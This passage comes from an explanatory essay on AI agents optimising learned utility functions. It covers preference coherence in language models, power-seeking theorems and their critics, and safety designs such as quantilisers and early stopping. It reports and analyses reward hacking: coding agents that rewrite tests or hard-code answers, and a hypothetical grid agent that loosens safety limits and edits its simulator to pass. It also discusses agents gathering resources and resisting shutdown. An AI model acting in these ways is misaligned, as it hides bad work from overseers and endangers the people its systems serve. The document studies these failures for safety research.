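In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between investment portfolios largely obeyed the axioms of utility theory, though they tended to favour one position on the list when the options were nearly identical.

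*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the preferences Mazeika and colleagues measured survived translation into seven languages and superficial changes of phrasing. But one reader who reran part of their study found that the size of the preferences depended heavily on how the question described the consequences. With the original wording, GPT-4o valued one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. When the question made clear that the people in the rejected option would die, the figure fell to 1.4. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, but agreed that the models don't contain a single utility function.

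Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies that remain, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, under a standard noisy ranking it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. They tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items, and nearly all combinations of model and set broke this rule by more than chance would explain. In one set of dilemmas about a runaway car, an OpenAI model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

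The rule assumes that all items are equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, so choices that break the rule can still fit their formula. A cycle like the one with the athlete would contradict the formula, under which the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. The two studies' results may also differ because the 500 outcomes were so varied. Noise rarely reverses a choice between options that are far apart in value, and Chawla and colleagues used closer comparisons and mostly smaller models.

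Chawla and colleagues often got better predictions by assuming that a model first picks one of several consistent rankings at random and then follows it. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B seemed to have one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five, though their method is less reliable at five. A planner that queried a model with several rankings at each step could switch from one goal to another, which would make it much more erratic than a planner with small random errors in its scores.

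Some software already uses a language model as a utility model for a person, by describing the person's tastes and asking how much they would pay for different items. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function could reproduce such answers. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If both cost the same, it should also estimate that the second would have to become $100 cheaper before the traveller was indifferent. If its average estimate is $60 instead, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers. Six models showed large inconsistencies of this kind across flights, apartments and hotels, and averaging repeated answers did not remove them. These errors are frozen but still inconsistent, because they depend on how the software asks the question.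 Software that always asks in the same way would not encounter the conflict.

Consistent choices between outcomes also don't show that a model works towards the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, but urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

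### Coding agents that game their graders

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported coding agents that gamed the tests meant to check their work. For example, an agent might rewrite a failing test or return the expected answers without doing the computation. The tests are the scorer here, and their error is that they pass bad work, so these cases show capable systems exploiting a scorer's errors.

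Cheating on tests doesn't look like noise, because a short description, "make the tests pass", covers most of the agent's behaviour. To cheat successfully, an agent has to find the tests, work out what they check, make a change that satisfies them and avoid breaking anything that would reveal the problem. If cheating took five such steps and an agent acting at random got each one right a tenth of the time, it would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. In some cases, the agent also set out its plan in its written reasoning before carrying it out.

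It is less clear how far the organisation extends. An agent may get a passing score on every run but by different methods, cheating on one attempt and solving the same problem honestly on the next, or using a different trick each time. Cheating on one task also doesn't require a goal that lasts beyond that task.

The method that Hägele and colleagues used would miss successful cheating. On software tasks, they measured error by the tests that an agent's code failed, so a program that passed every test by cheating would have an error of zero. That program could still be worthless to the developers, even though the agent had followed a sensible plan throughout.

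## Whether a wrong utility function limits the harm an agent can do

If errors in a learned utility function limit what an agent can achieve, they might also limit the damage it can do. Millidge hopes so, but the claim that errors cause incoherence is not enough to support this hope, because a planner can pursue a wrong goal quite consistently.

In his essay, Millidge concedes that a badly distorted utility function might not prevent a takeover. He expects discounting, which means giving later rewards less weight, to make a big difference. He thinks the incentive to seek power becomes extremely strong without it.

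Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit of reward per step with the resources it has. Alternatively, it can spend 100 steps gathering resources, earn nothing meanwhile, and then earn 1,000 units per step. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, gathering is the better choice when

γ¹⁰⁰ × 1,000 > 1

which requires a γ above about 0.933. With a γ of 0.9, gathering first is worth only 3% as much as starting at once. With a γ of 0.99, it is worth 366 times as much. It makes no difference to this calculation what the reward is for. An agent that wants something absurd has the same reason to gather resources as one that wants what its designers want, provided that more resources would bring it more of the absurd thing.

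### Random actions and arbitrary goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the danger comes from an agent's competence. In its model, the environment determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and the true utility function, V, gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designers can't write V down in full, so they give the agent a proxy, U, before it learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and adopts the policy with the highest expected U. Both functions are consequentialist objectives, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it. The model doesn't cover agents trained to imitate human actions.

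The comparison is between ignorance when choosing a policy and ignorance when choosing a reward function. The contemporary value is the highest average V that a policy can achieve if it is chosen without information about the environment or V. The primordial value is the highest average V that can result when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function chosen without that information.

A wrong utility function doesn't necessarily limit the harm an agent can do. If an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably fall over and stay there. But if a superintelligent robot maximises the output of an untrained network that scores camera images, it will rearrange its surroundings to produce whatever images score highest. The result might look nothing like the world people live in.

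Suppose, for example, that a robot has 1,000 possible policies. Of these, 990 leave it lying on the floor, where V is 0.5, and the other ten lead to ten different disasters, where V is 0. A randomly chosen policy has an average V of 0.495. Now give the robot an arbitrary reward function, under which each of the 11 outcomes is equally likely to score highest. It will choose the floor with probability 1/11, so the average V drops to about 0.045. The average drops because a capable planner can reach a rare outcome as easily as a common one, while random actions mostly produce the outcomes that many policies lead to.

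Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the average V falls below a safety threshold between these two values. They later replaced both values in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The upper one became the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower one became the value of a simple random course of events unrelated to human preferences. The severity of a failure depends on how much of the distance between them the agent loses. A robot that knocks over a vase loses hardly any of it. They decided against using the worst possible outcome as the lower value because a malicious agent would aim for it. They compare the harm they have in mind to the harm people do to animals when they cut down a rainforest for reasons unrelated to the animals.

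A practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy utility function rewards it for reducing power cuts and passing simulation tests. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. By contrast, an agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

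### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem concerns how much U must reveal about V. It assumes that the V of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the range of results the agent can bring about reveals nothing about V. For the agent's average V to reach the safety threshold t, U must satisfy

bits of information about V ≥ KL(t, q)/p

where

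KL(t, q) = t × log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

Here, KL is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities t and q. The baseline term q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of V when the agent maximises an arbitrary reward. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could produce it, averaged over the possible environments. The theorem uses p, the highest attainability of any outcome.

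The proof is easiest to follow in a toy case. Each outcome is good (V = 1) with probability q and otherwise bad (V = 0). The outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups. Once the agent starts work, it can reach every outcome in one group and none in the others. Each group is equally likely to be the reachable one, and the designers must finish U before they know which it is.

The agent chooses the outcome in the reachable group with the highest U, so its average V is the expected share of groups in which that outcome is good. If U carries no information about V, the highest-scoring outcome in each group is good with probability q. Raising that probability to t takes at least KL(t, q) bits. The designers have to supply these bits separately for each group, because knowing which outcomes are good in one group reveals nothing about the next. Concentrating on a few groups doesn't save any bits,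 since the number needed grows faster and faster as the probability rises above q. With 1/p groups, the total is at least KL(t, q)/p.

If t is 0.5 and q is 0.001, KL(t, q) is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, U must contain at least about 4 million bits of information about V, or half a megabyte. The table shows the minimum for other values, with t still at 0.5.

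| Highest attainability | q = 0.1 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 92 bytes | 500 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 92 kilobytes | 500 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 92 gigabytes | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

If people compare pairs of outcomes that developers picked without regard to V, each answer gives at most one bit of information. Collecting half a megabyte would then take at least 4 million comparisons, about 13 times as many as the largest dataset in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which would be expensive but possible. Collecting five hundred gigabytes would take at least 4 trillion, which is infeasible. The difference between these cases is almost entirely due to attainability, and nobody knows its value for a real agent.

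Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for the coding agent. In their example, an outcome is a full record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to write down. They think a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes, because any single one is so unlikely to be attainable. But KL(t, q) depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a good outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to write that outcome down. If one outcome in a thousand is good, about 10 bits are enough. KL(t, q) reaches terabytes only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They might be, if most possible records are meaningless data, but this is a further assumption.

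### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that learning V for one outcome reveals nothing about V for any other. Real reward models generalise, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known categories. V is the same throughout a category and independent between categories. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable category.

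They argue that this probably doesn't help much. If similar outcomes tend to be reachable together, an agent that can't reach one member of a category usually can't reach the others either. In the extreme case, a category is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound doesn't change.

The opposite assumption removes the problem almost entirely. Suppose a category contains ten million outcomes, and the agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each one. The agent can then reach at least one of them 99.995% of the time, and the bound drops from 4 million bits to 4. Real cases probably lie between the two assumptions, but the grid example looks closer to the second. Futures in which the grid runs safely differ in countless details, such as exactly when each customer switches on a kettle, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them.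 A low bound means only that this theorem gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, not that a crude U would be safe.

The gap between random actions and arbitrary goals is also an assumption. The toy case is set up so that a random policy is more likely to be good than a random outcome. It pairs policies with outcomes one to one, which can produce such a gap only because both lists are infinite. In a finite world, the gap requires many policies to lead to the same harmless outcomes, as they do for the robot that falls over.

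The theorem also requires the designers to fix U before the agent learns about its environment. Yet the environment contains evidence about V, because people have long been changing the world to suit themselves. The agent that Millidge describes keeps learning its utility function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Marklund and colleagues see this kind of learning as a possible remedy. The agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the designers could correct it as they watch it work. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

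The most important assumption for Millidge's hope, however, is that the agent knows its environment and maximises U exactly. The model can't test whether errors in U make an agent incompetent, because it assumes perfect competence. It does show that if an agent stays competent despite the errors, they give people no protection. Marklund and colleagues also point out that developers often deploy systems with frozen parameters, which don't explicitly maximise anything. Some researchers worry that these systems behave as if they did, and the theorem doesn't settle whether they are safe.

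### Why limited optimisation can beat none

A proxy that would be catastrophic under exact maximisation can still be useful when optimised weakly. In the third theorem, the agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then balances a higher expected U against the KL divergence from this starting point. The weight on U is λ, so λ = 0 means no optimisation and a large λ means strong optimisation.

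Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits about V the designers can supply, there is a U within that limit and a positive λ for which the average V is above the contemporary value. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in how good they really are.

To prove it, they multiply V by a small positive number η and add independent normal noise to get U. Making η small keeps the information in U as low as they like. As λ rises from zero, the noise favours good and bad policies equally, while the small share of V in the score favours good ones. The average V therefore starts to rise at a rate of

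η × average variance of V among the starting policies

If half of the starting policies have a V of 0.4 and half have a V of 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With an η of 0.1, V at first rises by 0.001 per unit of λ.

The researchers call this Goldilocks' Law. It fits the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which quality rose before it fell, and it supports Millidge's view that an agent can put only a limited amount of optimisation to good use. But the theorem shows only that a suitable U and λ exist. Developers can't build a proxy by adding noise to V, since they don't have V, and the theorem provides no method for finding the right λ for the proxy they do have. Millidge expects an agent beyond the limit to malfunction, whereas Marklund and colleagues expect it to succeed at something terrible.

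### Why power is useful for most goals

Many writers on AI safety expect an agent with a wrong utility function to have a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. They call this idea instrumental convergence. If the agent had no reason to do either, it might still be harmless.

Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among nine others. If U is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest, staying on is the best choice nine times out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They look at every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of every option after another. Under some conditions on the environment, and for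 every discount rate they consider, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second.

Reassigning rewards at random corrupts a utility function about as badly as possible. The agent's goals no longer reflect what its designers intended, but it usually still has a reason to stay switched on.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents with randomly generated utility functions. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, assuming for simplicity that a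 surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about the same outcomes as if it had been destroyed.

Tarsney excludes utility functions that give every outcome the same score. An agent with such a function has nothing to gain from power. Errors that make the scores more equal could therefore make an agent passive, but errors that only reshuffle the scores among outcomes would leave its interest in power intact.

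Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent prefers. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally will prefer the first position, while an agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the second. Neither position is more powerful for every goal, and Tarsney thinks most real choices involve trade-offs like this. His theorems predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal, than where even the strongest agents face serious rivals, in which case they predict little.

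### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these theorems show much about the danger from AI. He discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of a universe. Each region contains bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can destroy a 1 in one region to get a unit of energy, then use it to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere.

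Suppose U gives each 1 a weight of 0.9 in the region where people live and 1 in another region. The agent then gains 0.1 each time it moves a 1 out of the human region, so it continues until it has no 1s left to destroy there or no 0s left to fill in the other region. If V weights the human region slightly more than the other one, a small error in U has made people lose everything. Thorstad replies that the designers choose the weights and could easily give the human region a large one, so that the agent would move resources towards people. He adds that they could make the agent averse to risk or cap its utility.

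In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents which hardly discount the future will tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense, which is close to Millidge's remark about discounting. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for this conjecture.

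He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal under most reward functions. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents safe, or a clever agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose.

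His last objection is that agents don't get their goals by random reassignment. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create many more bad reassignments without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

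This objection gives serious reason to doubt that the theorems apply to a learned utility model. Training makes U agree with V on familiar cases, and a good language model rates most plans for mass harm low. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But Thorstad chose that plan himself, whereas a search favours plans that U overrates. A model could correctly reject nearly every plan for seizing power and still approve the one that the search finds.

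### When errors would disable an agent first

For Millidge's hope to hold, errors in U would have to stop an agent from carrying out harmful plans before it became capable enough to complete one. This is most plausible if the agent uses U at every stage of a plan. It might then abandon a takeover halfway because U wrongly gives the unfinished work a low score, just as it might abandon a building project. If U scores only the final outcome, the agent works out the intermediate steps from its knowledge of the world, and errors in U affect only which outcome it pursues.

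The errors would also have to disable the agent. They could make U roughly constant across the outcomes that power would make possible, or change so often that the agent never finishes anything. Heavy discounting of future utility would also help, though designers can build that in deliberately.

Unreliability gives only weak protection if an agent can try again. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps, and errors in U give each step a 10% chance of failing. A single attempt succeeds about 12% of the time, but at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. To prevent this, people would have to notice the early failures and stop the later attempts.

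An agent can also do harm by malfunctioning. Marklund and colleagues treat random behaviour as safe because an untrained agent can't do much. But if an agent running a power grid has a utility model that fails after deployment, it may still have all its skills and its access to the grid's controls. It could then cause a blackout even if it isn't power-seeking.

Commercial pressure makes it less likely that a wrong utility function will limit the harm an agent can do. Developers will quickly fix errors that make an agent useless, because nobody will pay for it, but they may not notice errors that leave it competent. Deployed agents will therefore tend to be competent despite their errors.

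## Agents built to stop before their utility model fails

Designers can limit how hard an agent optimises its learned utility function U, since errors in U won't reliably disable a dangerous agent. Some designs weaken the search, and others make the scoring more cautious. All of them need knowledge that designers may not have, such as how safe the base policy is or how wrong U could be.

### Choosing at random from the better options

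A quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by learned utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a base policy that gives each action the probability that a human would take it. The learned utility then steers the agent towards better actions among those people might plausibly take.

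With q = 0.01, the agent picks from the top 1%, so no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy. If actions have a cost that U leaves out, and this cost is never negative, then

expected cost for the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost for the base policy

Suppose people doing some job cause an accident once in a million decisions, and each accident costs $10 million. Their expected cost is $10 per decision, so the quantiliser's is at most $1,000, even if U ranks the accident above everything else. An agent that maximises such a U would cause the accident every time.

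A quantiliser can reach this limit. In the earlier decoy example, 1% of the answers have a U of 1 and a V of 0, and U is accurate on the rest, so U overestimates V by 0.01 on average. A 0.01-quantiliser chooses from the top 1% of answers, which are all decoys, so its average overestimate is 1, exactly 100 times as large.

The same factor limits success. If the base policy finds a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser finds it at most once in ten million. This limits how much the agent can change the world, but the limit comes from the base policy and q, so even a perfect utility model would not raise it.

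Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in a form that helps to choose q. Let k be the average amount by which U overestimates V on the base policy's actions. If U never underestimates V, then

average V ≥ average U of the top fraction q − k/q

and no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser with the best q. For example, suppose U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.02.

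| q | Average U | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base policy) | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −16.6 |

The best q here is about 0.05, but it would be about 0.3 if k were 0.2. Designers therefore need at least a rough idea of how much harm the base policy's actions do that U doesn't measure.

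The guarantee also depends on which way U can be wrong. If V can exceed U by any amount as well as fall short of it, we can infer very little from k, because rare hidden benefits in the base policy may offset rare hidden disasters. A quantiliser might keep the disasters and drop the benefits. Carey proves that in this case only copying the base policy has any guarantee. *when to use quantilization* suggests that this is the realistic case for a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions can have far-reaching side effects. Quantilisers are therefore easier to justify for narrow tasks.

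Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks by training them to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a hopping robot had to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned forward and fell over. On all three tasks, quantilisers did better by the true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. But only one quantiliser, on the hopping task with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

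Repeated decisions are a more serious weakness. A 0.01-quantiliser that makes ten choices can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as in the base distribution, which is hardly a limit. Designers could restore the factor of 100 by having the agent choose a whole ten-step plan at once, but the agent would lose most of its optimisation power because it would select from the top 1% only once for the entire plan.

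MIRI discusses another way an agent could get around its limit, which is to build a second agent without one. An agent that accepts any plan above some threshold might do this, since a maximiser would easily reach the threshold. A quantiliser is unlikely to build a maximiser if its base policy almost never does.

### When to stop training

Chatbot training usually limits optimisation with a KL penalty, which restricts the policy's average movement away from the base policy. A quantiliser instead limits how much more likely each action can become. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a billion to one in 10,000. This makes the action 100,000 times as likely but adds only about 0.001 to the KL divergence. A 0.01-quantiliser could raise the probability to at most one in ten million. When scores are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail completely.

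Developers can also stop training early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when to stop in small simulated worlds. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so U and V each have one fixed direction in which they increase fastest.

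The possible sets of frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Training roughly follows U's direction until it hits a face, then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises U. With each turn, its path points further away from U's direction. V rises at first if the angle between U and V is less than 90°, but it may start to fall after one of the turns.

Suppose the designers know that this angle is at most θ. V can fall only if training is moving at more than 90° to V's direction, and that can't happen while the path stays within 90° − θ of U's direction. Training should therefore stop when

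gain in U per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain from moving straight in U's direction

If θ is 30°, training stops once U is rising at less than 50% of its initial rate, and if θ is 10°, the threshold is 17%.

Karwowski and colleagues tried this in simple grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, V rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the kind of world. This loss occurs because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any V within the angle could start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

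Overestimating the angle θ only makes training stop too soon, but underestimating it can remove the protection altogether. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. They also suggest collecting more information about V when training stops, after which training could continue.

### Scoring options cautiously

Designers can change how an agent scores options without changing how it searches. A pessimistic planner ranks each option by a cautious estimate of its utility, so an option with a high but doubtful score ranks below one with a slightly lower but more certain score.

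Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and checking how much their scores differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) discusses three ways of combining these scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus some multiple of the variance. Suppose three models score one plan 5, 5 and 5 and another 9, 9 and 0. The second plan ranks higher on the average, 6 to 5. The first ranks higher on the lowest score, 5 to 0, and on the average minus a tenth of the variance, 5 to 4.2. None of these rules helps if all three models wrongly give a plan 9.

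*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises earlier evidence. Coste and colleagues found in experiments that cautious rules could greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when some of the training labels were wrong. But Gleave and Irving found that disagreement within their ensembles was only weakly related to the models' errors. They thought this was partly because all the members started from the same language model and so were too similar.

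The same idea works without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on different parts of the preference data, computes the reward each policy implies, and uses the lowest.

Yu and colleagues measure doubt with a single reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, and they subtract the prediction error from each answer's score. They designed the penalty to react to the features the reward model uses, which improved accuracy. On school mathematics with 512 candidates, their method reached 81.0%, compared with 74.9% at the same penalty weight when the small network predicted a random network's outputs instead.

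The planner can also ignore the reward model's score and use the penalty alone, picking the answer with the smallest prediction error. On BigBench-Hard, the set of unfamiliar reasoning tasks, this method was right 22.1% of the time with 512 candidates, about twice as often as combining the score and penalty. The planner therefore did best on these tasks without its utility model's score, even though this reward model did better than others of similar size. On school mathematics, combining the two was slightly better than using the penalty alone. Even so, a penalty can make a planner safer mainly by making it imitate ordinary behaviour.

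Caution at one stage of training can also increase reward hacking at the next. Developers often train a model on a fixed set of examples, then let it produce new answers and learn from their scores. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative training in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second when the hacking came from answers unlike the training data. This contradicts what developers tend to assume, which is that keeping the model close to the base policy in the first stage makes the second safer.

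### A utility model that knows when it is guessing

In a footnote to *agi will have learnt utility functions*, Millidge suggests that the agent should also learn how uncertain its utility model is. Very far from its training data, a correctly calibrated model would be so uncertain that the agent would have essentially no preference between actions. Millidge considers this "almost certainly safe" and presents it as a possible way to limit an agent's behaviour while people test and improve the agent.

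Uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent indifferent between plans. If a utility model assigns one plan an expected utility of 2.1 and another 2.0, each give or take 100, an argmax planner will still always choose the first. Millidge avoids this by combining uncertainty with a quantiliser or a similar rule. The expected utilities also have to converge, which happens if the model gives its scores little weight relative to a prior.

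Suppose the prior for every plan has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A strange plan scores 8, but the errors in scores for such plans have a standard deviation of 10, so the corrected estimate is only 0.08. A familiar plan scores 0.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.1, so its estimate stays at about 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the familiar plan. It becomes indifferent only when all its options are strange, so calibration works better than Millidge describes when the agent has familiar options.

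Calibration is much less certain to hold during a search. Developers might check it by testing whether the model's 95% intervals contain the true utility of 95% of ordinary plans. If they do, then out of 1,000 such plans, about 50 will have a true utility outside the interval, and about 25 of those will have one below it. A planner looking for the highest cautious estimate will favour those 25, so it exploits errors in the uncertainty estimate just as a simpler planner exploits errors in the score.

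An ideal Bayesian model with the right prior would not have this problem, because its estimate for each plan would already account for all the information in the score. But a test on ordinary plans can't show that a model is ideal. The rare-error scorer could report almost no uncertainty about anything and still be right 999 times in 1,000. Gleave and Irving's result suggests that real uncertainty estimates fall well short of the ideal.

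Whether indifference is safe depends on what the agent does when it is indifferent. An indifferent agent at least has no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. If it sends random signals to a robot's motors, the robot will probably fall over. But if it repeatedly chooses at random among ten valid database commands, one of which deletes the backups, it will probably delete them within seven choices. A car on a motorway is in danger if its controller has no preference between steering angles.

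A better response to indifference is to follow the base policy. *when to use quantilization* points out that if U is completely flat, an agent has something to lose and nothing to gain by departing from human behaviour. An agent that follows its base policy is as safe as that policy is in the situation. Stopping to ask a person may be safer still, if there is time.

### Turner's case against maximising a score

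Alexander Turner, who helped prove the theorem about power-seeking, argued in 2022 that designers should not try to make this kind of planner safe. His argument covers any system in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. Even if the grader is meant to measure how many diamonds a plan will produce, the system aims for high grades, so a plan that exploits an error in the grader to get a high grade serves that aim as well as one that would produce many diamonds.

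He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or make him care about choosing plans that she would rate as hard-working. At first, the boy behaves the same way in both cases. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that involves being near the gym. A boy who cares about her ratings will start spending time there as he gets better at predicting them, while a boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for quirks in her ratings.

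Turner objects that this design makes the parts of a system work against each other, since the planner looks for ways to fool the grader while the designers try to make the grader impossible to fool. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a planner as intelligent as itself. He thinks even a grader for a simple goal, such as planting flowers, would fail under a strong enough search, just as a grader for human values would. He takes this as a sign that the problem lies in the design, not the goals.

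Turner doesn't object to grading itself. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but isn't searching for whatever plan would score highest on "sounds fun". He would prefer an agent whose values also shape which plans it thinks of and how long it considers them. Such an agent could still make mistakes, but it wouldn't search for plans that its grader overrates.

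Critics replied that any planner guided by a value function searches for that function's errors, whether or not the agent cares about its own score. One critic imagined an agent trained to earn money, whose value function rates counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. The agent might print a million counterfeit dollars without deceiving itself, and by its own values it would have succeeded. A defender of Turner's view answered that training would have strengthened the habits that led to real money. The agent would use its planner to find ways to earn money, not to maximise the output of its value function, so it would have no particular reason to think of counterfeiting.

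The critics are right about the planners Millidge describes. A best-of-n search has no motives, but it still selects for errors that raise the score. Turner's design would reduce that selection because the agent would compare fewer plans and generate them without using the function that judges them. The second condition is hard to maintain because reinforcement learning often trains the part that proposes actions on the judgements of the part that evaluates them. If the evaluator overrates blue diamonds, the proposer may learn to look for blue things and later paint its diamonds blue.

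The two sides came closest to agreeing about sampling. If a program searches all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest, it may find a meaningless pattern. The defender predicted that if the program instead drew 10,000 images from a generator trained on real faces, the five highest-scoring ones would still be faces. The critic agreed, provided that nobody trains the generator to raise the detector's score. But 10,000 samples provide only about 13 bits of selection. If it takes n bits to get an image from the generator that fools the detector, designers can safely use slightly fewer, but nobody has a general way to find n.

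### Whether cautious agents can compete

A common objection to all these designs is that an agent that maximises will beat one that doesn't, given the same starting resources, so developers would be under pressure to remove the limits. Turner thinks the opposite is true because maximising wastes effort. An agent that considers every possible plan also has to protect its utility function from the worst of them, whereas a sensible agent would never spend time on those plans.

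His critics answered that a realistic maximiser would use an efficient search instead of checking plans one by one. They argued that improving this search would make the maximiser better at finding both good plans and plans that fool the scorer.

Whether a quantiliser outperforms an agent that searches harder depends on the scorer's errors. With the half-noise scorer from earlier, a 0.01-quantiliser achieves an average V of 1.9, while an agent that takes the best of a million candidates achieves 3.4. With the rare-error scorer, the quantiliser achieves 2.4, which is better than taking the best of 1,000 candidates (1.4) but worse than taking the best of a million (3.2). If errors are heavy-tailed, a harder search may never match the quantiliser.

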